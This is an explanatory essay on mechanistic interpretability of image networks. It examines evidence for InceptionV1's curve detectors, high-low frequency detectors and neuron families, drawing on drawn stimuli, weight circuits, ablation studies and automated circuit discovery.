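Whether curve detectors respond only to curves depends partly on how curve detection is defined. The team counts weak responses to edges and angles as part of curve detection, so only a response to something unrelated could refute the claim.

### Rotating photographs

The team took photographs that excited one curve detector and rotated them. The subject and the colours stay the same, and only the angle changes. A plot of a neuron's response against the angle is a tuning curve, and a plot of the whole family's responses to the same rotation is a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's response formed a bump of roughly Gaussian shape:

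$$r_k(\theta)\approx A_k\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(\theta-\theta_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the preferred angle of neuron $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the width of the bump and $A_k$ is its height. Each neuron's activation rises as the previous one's falls. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, their preferred angles would be 36 degrees apart. With a width of 18 degrees, a curve halfway between two of them would activate each to about 61% of its maximum.

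This is direct evidence for the family claim and some support for causality, since a neuron that responded to an object's texture would probably keep firing when the object turned. But the ten neurons do not cover the circle evenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later investigated these gaps.

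### Drawing curves

For finer control, the team wrote a program that draws a curve with a chosen orientation and radius. They varied both values over a grid and plotted each neuron's responses as a heat map. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves with an orientation and curvature similar to those in its optimised image, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet.

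A rough calculation shows how rare such a response is. Suppose a neuron fires on 11% of patches, as 3b:379 does, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$. Its average activation over all patches, including those where it doesn't fire, is then $0.11m$, and the standard deviation is about $0.46m$, so 24 standard deviations above average is about $11m$. Only about two patches in a million would activate the neuron that strongly. Simple drawings are therefore superstimuli, much like optimised images.

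The drawings are nevertheless better evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire. The team based that claim on the optimised images and the attribution pictures, but an optimiser can add details besides the curve. A person chose what went into the drawings, which showed a curve without the clock or wheel it usually appears with.

The heat maps also showed that the neurons fired over a wide range of radii, although Olah and colleagues describe them as responding to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. The region of strong response was roughly triangular, because tight curves excited a neuron over more orientations than shallow ones did. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through $L/r$ radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, 57 degrees if it is 60, and 6 degrees if it is 600. A tight curve therefore contains a stretch at the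 preferred angle over a wider range of rotations.

The team also varied the colours and compared filled shapes with outlines. These changes made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons largely ignore cosmetic properties. The arrangement of colours does matter somewhat, since Olah and colleagues report that the neurons prefer different colours on the two sides of the curve.

### A curve, or only a matching tangent?

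The neurons tolerated different radii, and they responded partially to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations. They may therefore respond to any shape if part of its outline runs along the tangent of the preferred curve.

To test this, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines. The heat map showed two lines of activation, one for each arm. The neuron responded when either arm lined up with the tangent, so a matching tangent does contribute to the response. The response was strongest where the two lines of activation touched, which is where the whole angle looked most like the preferred curve.

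The team then rounded the corner in steps until the angle had become a smooth arc. The peak response rose with every step, and the space between the two lines of activation gradually filled in to form the triangle seen for curves. The rise in the peak indicates that the neurons respond to more than a matching tangent. Among these shapes, they respond most strongly to curves, but they also respond to angles.

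Rotating a curve by 180 degrees also helps separate the two explanations. The rotated curve has the same tangent directions but bulges the other way, so a tangent detector should respond to both. The team tested this with radial tuning curves, which plot the response to each orientation as a distance from the centre of a circle. A neuron with one preferred orientation appears as a single petal. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, many curve detectors have a small second petal opposite the main one, which the team calls an echo. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. In the photographs, 3b:379 was also strongly inhibited by curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, which would not happen with a plain tangent detector.

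*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) later automated a similar comparison for mixed3b. Gorton recorded the layer's activations for each image in 16 rotations and their mirror images, then trained a network to find features that describe all 32 versions together. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn. These features are learned combinations of neurons, so the result doesn't test the ten neurons themselves, but it shows that the layer as a whole distinguishes curves from lines.

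### Fragile responses and perpendicular lines

The triangles in the heat maps broke up into wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or radius could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, although a person could barely see the difference. The team concluded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust", and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as conv2d1.

The neurons respond to curves across a wide range of orientations and radii, but they may respond much less to one curve than to a nearly identical one, which limits the claim that they detect curves in general. The drawings varied only in orientation and radius, while an input image for InceptionV1 has 150,528 values (224 × 224 × 3). The team expected that changes to individual pixels could exploit this sensitivity even more effectively.

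The neurons also fire slightly more when there are small lines perpendicular to the curve on either side of it, a response that the word "curve" does not cover. The team calls this combing and offered several possible explanations, but did not clearly favor any of them. Many curves in photographs have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might help the network detect fur, or increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. It could also be a side effect of how the network builds these neurons. Perpendicular lines inhibit some earlier edge detectors, and the network may use this as an easy substitute for a different kind of inhibition.

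The team built a prototype that used the curve detectors to trace curves in photographs. It picked out lines and curves clearly, but combing caused it to also draw unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges it traced. "Curve detector" is therefore a good but incomplete description of what these neurons do.

### How drawings can mislead

Two years before the Distill team published its tests, neuroscientists had tried drawn shapes on a whole network. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, used 362 white shapes from experiments on V4, a region of the monkey brain that responds to the outlines of objects. They showed them to all 22,096 distinct units of AlexNet and fitted each unit's responses with a model of the form

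$$R(c,a)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Bigr)$$

where $c$ is the curvature of a piece of the outline and $a$ is its angular position around the shape's centre. The model describes a unit that responds, for example, to a sharp point at the upper left.

Many units fitted the model well, and controls suggested that this was not an accident. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the correlation between model and response fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. In an untrained copy of the network, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5.

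One unit in the second layer, Conv2-113, had a correlation of 0.78, and its eight favourite shapes all had a sharp point at the upper left. In photographs, however, the unit responded best to straight lines at a particular orientation, and the pointed shapes had excited it because their long sides ran in that direction. When the shapes were moved just 13 pixels to the left, the unit still fired at 87% of its maximum strength overall, but which shapes excited it had almost nothing to do with which had excited it before.

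Conv2-113 passed a demanding statistical test but was still mislabeled, because the test shapes did not separate a point from the lines that form it. The Distill team's drawn edges and angles guard against this mistake, but drawings can rule out only the alternatives that someone thinks to draw. A curve detector that also fired for cat faces would pass every test with drawn curves and angles, so the claim that these neurons respond only to curves still depends mainly on the photographs and on Cammarata's labels.

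Checking a neuron's responses to photographs can change how researchers label it, as happened with 4a:406, one layer after the ten curve detectors. Its radial tuning curve suggests a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires for the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team concluded that it was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

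They also used this neuron to show that labelling can be subjective. People usually think of curves and coffee cups as different kinds of things, and most layers of the network separate them. But in mixed4a abstract shapes are turning into objects, so a researcher has to judge which label fits. The label affects whether the neuron counts as pure, because it has two unexplained secondary responses if it is a curve detector but may have none if it is a detector for the rims of cups and pans.

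### Ten features or one?

Each detector takes over smoothly from the last, which supports the claim that they form a family but also raises the question of whether the network has ten curve features or one that varies with angle. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, repeated the sweep of drawn curves on InceptionV1. They trained a network to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few groups of directions, called blocks. One block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation.

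As the drawn curve rotated, the block's contribution to the activation vector traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The wave that repeats once accounted for 59% of the variance, the wave that repeats twice for 18%, and the wave that repeats three times for 12%. They link the wave that repeats twice, which is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, to earlier reports of curve neurons whose responses repeat after half a turn.

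Narrowly tuned neurons can arise from a continuous feature of this kind. If $\theta$ is the angle between the drawn curve and the preferred one, a neuron might compute

$$\max(0,\;\cos\theta+\cos2\theta+\cos3\theta-0.1)$$

This neuron fires only within about 44 degrees of its preferred angle. With the first wave alone and the same bias, it would fire within about 84 degrees. Ten neurons that add the waves with different shifts would produce ten overlapping bumps, much like the joint tuning curve.

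Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons give a "fractured view" of one continuous curve feature. Their method looks for such groups of directions, so finding one does not prove that the network treats orientation as a single thing. Both accounts predict the tuning curves, so the curves cannot show which is correct. A clean tuning curve also does not show that neurons are the right unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports similar radial tuning curves for sparse autoencoder features in another type of image network, where human raters found such features easier to interpret than neurons.

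None of this undermines the simpler claim that these neurons respond to curves. The drawings are strong evidence for causality and good evidence for generality over broad ranges of radius and colour. The rotated photographs support the family claim, apart from the gaps, and purity has the weakest support of the four claims.

### Why ten neurons are a poor sample

The team picked the ten curve detectors because curves are simple to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, not at random. The ten are also near-copies of one another, so their passes are closer to one independent pass than to ten. If ten randomly chosen neurons had all passed, the team could have been 95% confident that at least 74% of neurons would pass, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$.

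Curve detectors make up about 2% of the 480 neurons in mixed3b. The team found no simple description for many other neurons in the layer, including some that seem to be a step toward detecting animal body parts but also respond to much else. Drawing a series of test images for a neuron requires a hypothesis about what it detects.

Even when there is a hypothesis about what a neuron detects, simple drawings become less useful for testing it in later layers. In AlexNet, 13% of units did not respond to any of the 362 shapes. Pospisil and colleagues also examined the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 cells. The best photograph excited these units about twice as strongly as the best shape in the second to fourth layers, and more than eight times as strongly in the last. Olah and colleagues suggest testing InceptionV1's dog-head neurons with heads rendered from a 3D model instead.

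## Do the weights between neurons support the labels?

A neuron's weights determine what it can respond to. If 3b:379 also fired for cat faces, it would need positive weights from earlier neurons that react to parts of cats, and a researcher could look for those weights without guessing which pictures to draw. Reading the weights can reveal a second function that tests with drawn curves and angles would miss.

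Checking labels against the weights requires labels at both ends of a connection. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 workshop talk, Olah divides reverse engineering into two steps: understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them. A strong positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron makes both labels more plausible. If the wheel neuron strongly excited a neuron labelled "floppy ear", at least one of the labels would probably be wrong or incomplete.

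The evidence from the weights is only partly independent of the evidence from images. Any neuron that reliably fires for curves must have weights that produce this response, but people may not be able to understand how they do so. The response could come from hundreds of inputs with no visible pattern, and Olah and colleagues expected to find "something quite messy" when they began.

### From short curves to longer ones

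The curve detectors in mixed3b mainly combine the outputs of line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues show the 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. Strong positive weights trace a curve across the grid, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore responds most when short curves line up along the whole length of its preferred curve.

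An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights at every point along the curve. When the early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the later one's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. The whole pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

The negative weights could explain why many early curve detectors have an echo, a weak response to the upside-down curve, while those in mixed3b have none. Suppose a later neuron takes input from five points along an upward curve. At each point it has a weight of 1 from an early detector for upward curves and −1 from one for downward curves. Each early detector outputs 2 for its own curve and 0.5 for the upside-down one. An upward curve gives 5 × (2 − 0.5) = 7.5. A downward curve gives 5 × (0.5 − 2) = −7.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. With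 only the positive weights, the downward curve would still give 2.5, so the later neuron would have an echo too.

Later neurons that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, which also fits the label. This evidence is less specific, because a circle detector might also use input from a neuron that detected round objects.

Weights that fit the neurons' labels support those labels, but they do not show that neurons are the best unit of analysis. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports similar connections between sparse autoencoder features in three other image networks, where features for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors.

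### Dogs facing left and right

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to dog heads. Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit for heads facing left and right. The first three layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, and each pathway inhibits the other. Neurons in the last layer have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

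The positions of the weights are also informative. Some neurons in the circuit respond to a head and neck together, and their weights favour a head only on the side where it belongs. Where the pathways merge, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts can fall at the same point.

These details are good evidence that such neurons do not just respond to dog fur or to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. A jumble detector might have much the same top images as a head detector, but there would be no reason for its weights to favour a head on one particular side of the neck. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced something so elaborate, since a jumble detector would have been an easier way to recognise dogs from both sides.

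But the diagram leaves out part of the mechanism. Olah and colleagues acknowledge in a note that parts of heads also influence the later neurons more directly, without going through the left and right pathways. They don't estimate how much of the response comes from this more direct influence.

### A curve detector written by hand

Someone who understands how the network detects curves should be able to build a curve detector without copying the weights. *Curve Circuits* describes an attempt to do this. Olah made the first version, a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, and Cammarata expanded it for the article. It covers hundreds of neurons in five layers and has around 50,000 weights.

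The first layer of the hand-set network contains Gabor filters, which respond to short stripes at a particular angle. These combine into rough line detectors, then into clear line and early curve detectors, and finally into full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron should detect, as they do in the 5 × 5 grid. Repeating one rule at different angles produces a family of neurons, so a short program can set many weights.

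The team showed drawn curves to both networks and plotted the responses. The hand-set neurons approximated InceptionV1's learned neurons across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

This is strong evidence that the explanation has no large gap. A network missing an essential step would not detect curves, even if nobody had noticed the omission in a verbal account. The result also supports the labels of the intermediate neurons, because the program used lines and early curves as its building blocks.

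The hand-set version is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves only in this way. Different weights can produce similar outputs, and the team compared the networks on the kind of image that both should respond to. The hand-set version performs worse with colours and textures, which suggests that some of the weights it lacks are useful in the original.

### What the weight diagrams leave out

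Most curve detectors of mixed3b are in its 5 × 5 branch, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* notes, so their grids show weights multiplied across a bottleneck. Let $U_{mj}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ to channel $m$ of the bottleneck, and $V_{km}(u,v)$ the weight from that channel to the later neuron $k$ at offset $(u,v)$. The diagrams show

$$\tilde W_{kj}(u,v)=\sum_m V_{km}(u,v)\,U_{mj}$$

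*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) calls these products expanded weights. The products are accurate as long as every channel in the bottleneck is firing. When a channel is silent, its ReLU blocks everything that would have passed through it, but the product still includes that channel's contribution.

Voss and colleagues prefer to skip the bottlenecks because these narrow layers compress so much information that their channels often have several unrelated meanings. The same calculation works across whole layers. For instance, neuron 208 of mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights from one layer further back show more simply that it responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

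Expanded weights can also hide a real connection. Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Let $d$ be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. In a simplified version, one earlier neuron outputs $\max(0,d)$, another outputs $\max(0,-d)$, and the boundary detector adds them to get $|d|$. Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, so the sum becomes $d-d=0$ even though fine texture does affect the detector. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the weights from conv2d2 to neuron 345. One remedy is to calculate the gradient for a particular image, which reflects the neurons active there.

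Small weights are a harder problem. A curve detector in mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights, and a diagram can show only the largest. Suppose 5,000 of them have a size of 0.01, half positive and half negative. Their effects cancel if an image activates all these inputs equally, but an image that activates only the 2,500 inputs with positive weights, each at a level of 1, adds 25 to the pre-activation, as much as 50 weights of 0.5 would. Voss and colleagues do not know how much of the mechanism lies in the small weights, but they suspect it could be important.

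The published circuits are also a selected sample, because the team could interpret a weight only when it already understood both of the neurons it connected. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. If the understood neurons were spread at random, about 9% of possible connections would join two of them (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 64% in the early layers (0.8 × 0.8). The examples therefore do not show how often the weights make sense across the whole network.

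### Finding circuits automatically

Using a program to choose the connections can reduce this selection problem. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justified the choice of connections in the Distill diagrams, such as one in which a car neuron gets its input from detectors of windows, wheels and car bodies. They estimated how much each kernel, the grid of weights between two neurons, affected a chosen neuron. They then removed the kernels with the smallest effect and measured how well the remaining circuit's output correlated with the original neuron's on 2,000 images.

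One study tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including an Inception model. Selecting kernels by their estimated effect preserved the neurons' responses better than selecting them by the size of their weights. Reading only the largest weights therefore looks less safe, because a large weight from a neuron that seldom fires may matter less than a moderate weight from one that fires often. But the study ranked kernels across all earlier layers, while the Distill team usually compared the inputs to one neuron, where weight size should be a better guide.

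For one neuron in AlexNet, the method reduced 12,864 kernels to 13 and kept the output highly correlated with the original. The remaining circuit was small enough to draw in full, back to the pixels. It mostly seemed to detect a magenta dot slightly right of centre, which is a much simpler label than the neuron's optimised image suggested.

Other neurons lost their original responses much sooner as Hamblin and colleagues removed kernels. Among 896 neurons in AlexNet, some kept their responses with only 0.1% of the kernels, but results varied widely when few kernels remained. Simple circuits therefore exist, but a few attractive examples would make them seem more common than they are.

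Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to test whether a network builds circles from arcs. They took a neuron in AlexNet that appeared to detect concentric circles and extracted a circuit for its response to a single arc. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for another angle shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, and again different circuits handled different angles. These results support the idea that circle detectors combine arcs, though they come from AlexNet rather than InceptionV1.

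Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, developed a method that starts from a few example images of a concept and traces which neurons depend on each other across layers. They applied it to an InceptionV1 that they had trained further on CatFish, a dataset in which they knew how the concepts combined, and report that it recovered these relationships. Hand-drawn circuits lack this useful check, because researchers have no correct answer to compare with the dog-head diagram. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticises the method for merging everything into one circuit per concept, and extracts several smaller circuits instead.

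A small circuit can perform well and still be a poor description of the network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They replaced the full network's output for that category with the circuit's output and scored how well the network then recognised the category. The typical circuit needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the original score. With about 13% of the connections, the score typically rose to 188% of the original. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition. If so, the best-scoring circuits leave out part of what the network does.

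The size of a circuit also depends on the procedure. Andrade and Konkle (2025) applied a related method to the same network in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. Their circuits kept roughly half of the weights on average and about 91% of the accuracy, and the circuits for most categories overlapped heavily.

A network also may not contain a single correct circuit for a task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) studied connections between larger components of vision transformers, not between single neurons. Fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to recognise a class almost perfectly. But searches using different images of the same class found circuits with an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the network. The dog-head diagram may likewise be one of several that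 fit about equally well.

Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few connections would remove the problem of small weights. Sparsity now looks less likely to be enough, because *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Switching neurons off

Weights show how a neuron could affect later ones. Researchers can test whether the network relies on the neuron by setting its activation to zero (ablation) and seeing what changes. This is also Freiesleben's second condition for saying that part of a network represents a concept.

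Olah's slides report one such experiment on the dog circuit. When the team removed the detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This error fits the label, and removing a general detector of fur or snouts would not obviously cause it. But the slides give the result only a single line, which is weaker evidence than a full experiment comparing many neurons and both directions.

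Larger studies of other networks seemed to contradict the idea that interpretable neurons matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favoured one category:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the others. Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. They warned that optimised images and other methods that focus on highly selective neurons may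 be misleading.

Their measure captures selectivity for categories, not for features such as curves. If curves were equally common in every category, a perfect curve detector would have a selectivity of zero. A neuron that output 1 for 100 dog breeds and 0 for 900 other categories would score about 0.82. The study is therefore more relevant to dog-head neurons than to curve detectors. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. The negative correlation also came mostly from early layers, where one would expect widely useful neurons to favour no particular category.

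Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy for some categories while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron reduced accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

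Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the damage, because some categories will do badly by chance. But the same problem applies to removing random directions, and Zhou and colleagues found that this did less damage to single categories. This supports both the labels and the choice of neurons over random directions. The effects of removing neurons also added up. Removing the five most important neurons for a category reduced its accuracy by 28 points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

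Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation shows only what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on a neuron. To test whether networks need selective neurons at all, they rewarded or penalised selectivity during training. In ResNet18, a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

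A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. This is strong evidence that networks can classify images without neurons that favour particular categories, but it does not show that networks trained without the penalty make no use of such neurons. The role of these neurons may also change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage early in training than later.

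The closest evidence for neurons like the curve detectors comes from a study by Ukita, cited by Leavitt and Morcos. It found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference. Leavitt and Morcos accept that selectivity for orientation may matter even if selectivity for categories does not. They also warn that removing one neuron can have little effect when others do the same job. InceptionV1's curve detectors have overlapping tuning, so the network might lose one with little damage and still depend heavily on the group.

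## What do families of similar neurons add to the case?

Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of features in InceptionV1's early layers, like the curve detectors, seem to come in several versions that differ in angle, size or hue. The Distill team calls such a group a neuron family. Families make labels more believable, because a mistaken label is unlikely to fit a whole set of neurons in the same orderly way. They also raise the possibility that the family is the real unit of analysis and each neuron is only part of it.

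### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

In 2020 the team published a catalogue that sorts all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. It grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. He and his colleagues looked at optimised images, real images and the weights into and out of each neuron. Some neurons were later the subject of whole articles, while others got only a few minutes of attention.

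The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which detect edges at a particular angle. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, because one filter misses edges at some positions and its negative detects edges there. In conv2d1, "complex Gabor" neurons combine several of these filters and respond to an edge almost regardless of its exact position or which side is dark.

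A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a filter outputs $\max(0,\cos\varphi)$ for stripes shifted by $\varphi$, and its negative outputs $\max(0,-\cos\varphi)$. Their sum is $|\cos\varphi|$, which still falls to zero at some shifts. Adding a second pair, a quarter of a cycle away, gives

$$|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

This stays between 1 and 1.41 for every shift. The complex neuron's stability therefore comes from the set of filters, and no single filter has it.

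About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 are line detectors, and the layer also has tiny curve and corner detectors. In mixed3a, some neurons detect the absence of colour, mainly through negative weights from colour detectors. Mixed3b has boundary detectors, which combine edges with changes of colour and texture to find where one object ends and another begins.

The team described its families as "ad-hoc, human defined collections". It suspected that some were real, but said that many others were categories of convenience or groupings it had little confidence in. It defended grouping neurons this way by pointing to Mendeleev, who sorted the chemical elements before anyone could explain why they fell into groups. That is a fair reason to make a catalogue, but it doesn't show that the families match real divisions in the network.

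For mixed3b, the team compared its labels with those from Network Dissection, the automatic method of Bau and colleagues. Network Dissection gave many neurons that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors other labels, which they matched only weakly. These labels often named objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. Neuron 3b:372, for example, matched "cat" best, but it seems to respond to whiskers pointing left.

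The disagreement probably comes mostly from the automatic method's limited vocabulary, but the team was also judging its own labels. A neutral test would have to compare both sets of labels on new images.

### Fifteen neurons that nobody expected

Curve detectors are an easy case because people already knew to look for curves. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are a better test of whether researchers can understand neurons they would not have thought to look for. Each responds to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or blurred texture (low frequency) on the other.

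*High-Low Frequency Detectors* tests this description with both optimised and real images. The optimised images all show the contrast between the two textures. When the team added the diversity term for neuron 3a:136, the contrast remained while other details changed. The real images that excite this neuron most include a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, both in focus against a blurred background. But the neuron also fires for the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark, so it responds to the change in texture even where there is no object boundary.

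The team then drew patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded over a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

This is good evidence for the label, though less thorough than the evidence for the curve detectors. The real images were only those that activated the neuron most strongly, and nobody labelled a sample of weaker responses by hand, so a weak second function could have gone unnoticed.

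The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors in a way that fits their label. The team ranked mixed3b neurons by the overall strength of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries. Photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background, so a change in texture is a useful clue to an edge. Positive weights from the detectors help neurons such as 3b:345 find a boundary, and negative weights can signal that a region has to continue without a break.

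### Two combinations instead of 192 neurons

The high-low frequency detectors could get their orientation from earlier neurons that are already oriented, or from the spatial arrangement of earlier neurons that are not. The weights from conv2d2 favour the second explanation. Most of the strong weights into neuron 3a:110 are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. This divides the earlier neurons into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and the same two clusters supply all the high-low frequency detectors.

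To check that these clusters were real, the team used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler patterns. For detector $k$, earlier neuron $j$ and offset $(u,v)$, it amounts to

$$W_{kj}(u,v)\approx S_{kH}(u,v)\,C_{Hj}+S_{kL}(u,v)\,C_{Lj},\qquad C_{Hj},\,C_{Lj}\ge 0$$

The numbers $C_{Hj}$ and $C_{Lj}$ state how much neuron $j$ belongs to the high-frequency factor and the low-frequency factor. The grids $S_{kH}$ and $S_{kL}$ state where each factor excites or inhibits detector $k$, so they can be negative. (The same researchers also factorized activations, which is a different use of the method.)

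Each factor is a weighted set of neurons in conv2d2, and no single neuron dominates either one. The five largest weights in the high-frequency factor are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those in the low-frequency factor range from 0.44 down to 0.34.

The team optimised an image for each factor and got a fine texture for one and a coarse texture for the other. It then tested both factors on single-frequency patterns drawn at many angles. Both mostly ignored the angle, and each responded to the frequencies it is named for. The high-frequency factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear in the detectors' optimised images.

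With these two parts, the mechanism is short enough to calculate by hand. Let $H$ and $L$ be the outputs of the two factors on each side of a patch. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\;(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})-(L_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{right}})\bigr)$$

If the left side gives $H=4$ and $L=1$ and the right side gives $H=1$ and $L=4$, the result is 3 + 3 = 6. Fine texture on both sides gives zero, as does the original patch rotated by 180 degrees.

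Each of the fifteen detectors has a 3 × 3 grid of expanded weights from each of the 192 neurons in conv2d2, which makes 25,920 weights in total. Describing them with two factors takes only 654 numbers, with 2 × 192 for the neurons and 15 × 2 × 9 for the grids. The article does not report how closely the factors reproduce the original weights.

In the simplest account of this family, the parts are therefore combinations of neurons. If the factorization were exact, a high-low frequency detector would receive only the sums $H$ and $L$ at each position. Its input could be the same whether one fine-texture neuron responded strongly or several responded more weakly. Someone who labelled all 192 neurons separately would still have to add up their responses to explain what the detector does.

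For example, the individual label of neuron conv2d2:181 is a poor guide to its role in this circuit. By itself, the neuron looks like a detector of texture contrast with its own orientation. If neuron 3a:70 used that orientation, the weights between the two should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor, perhaps because conv2d2:181 responds more strongly to fine patterns.

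Single neurons still matter. The method relies on the neuron basis, because the condition that $C$ cannot be negative makes sense only with neurons as the axes. The neurons in each factor also have related meanings, and a sum of fine-texture detectors is much easier to understand than a sum of unrelated neurons.

The architecture may also have helped. The weights pass through a bottleneck, which the team acknowledges could make the factors unusually clear. They found similar factors in networks without the bottleneck, so the architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

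### Rotated neurons and rotated weights

The rotation of these detectors is an example of equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is an image patch, $f(x)$ lists the ten activations, and $g$ is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the patch should then move each activation to the next neuron in the list. In InceptionV1 this is only approximately true, because the ten neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced.

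Families of line detectors vary in orientation and repeat after half a turn, while some texture detectors repeat after a quarter turn. Colour detectors vary in hue, circle detectors vary in size (usually across different layers), and many neurons in the middle layers have a mirror-image counterpart. Olah and colleagues also include looser families, such as detectors for dog heads with long and short snouts.

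When the image rotates, the activations mostly change places among the neurons. This is some evidence for the neuron basis, because with randomly chosen directions each new value would generally be a mixture of many old ones.

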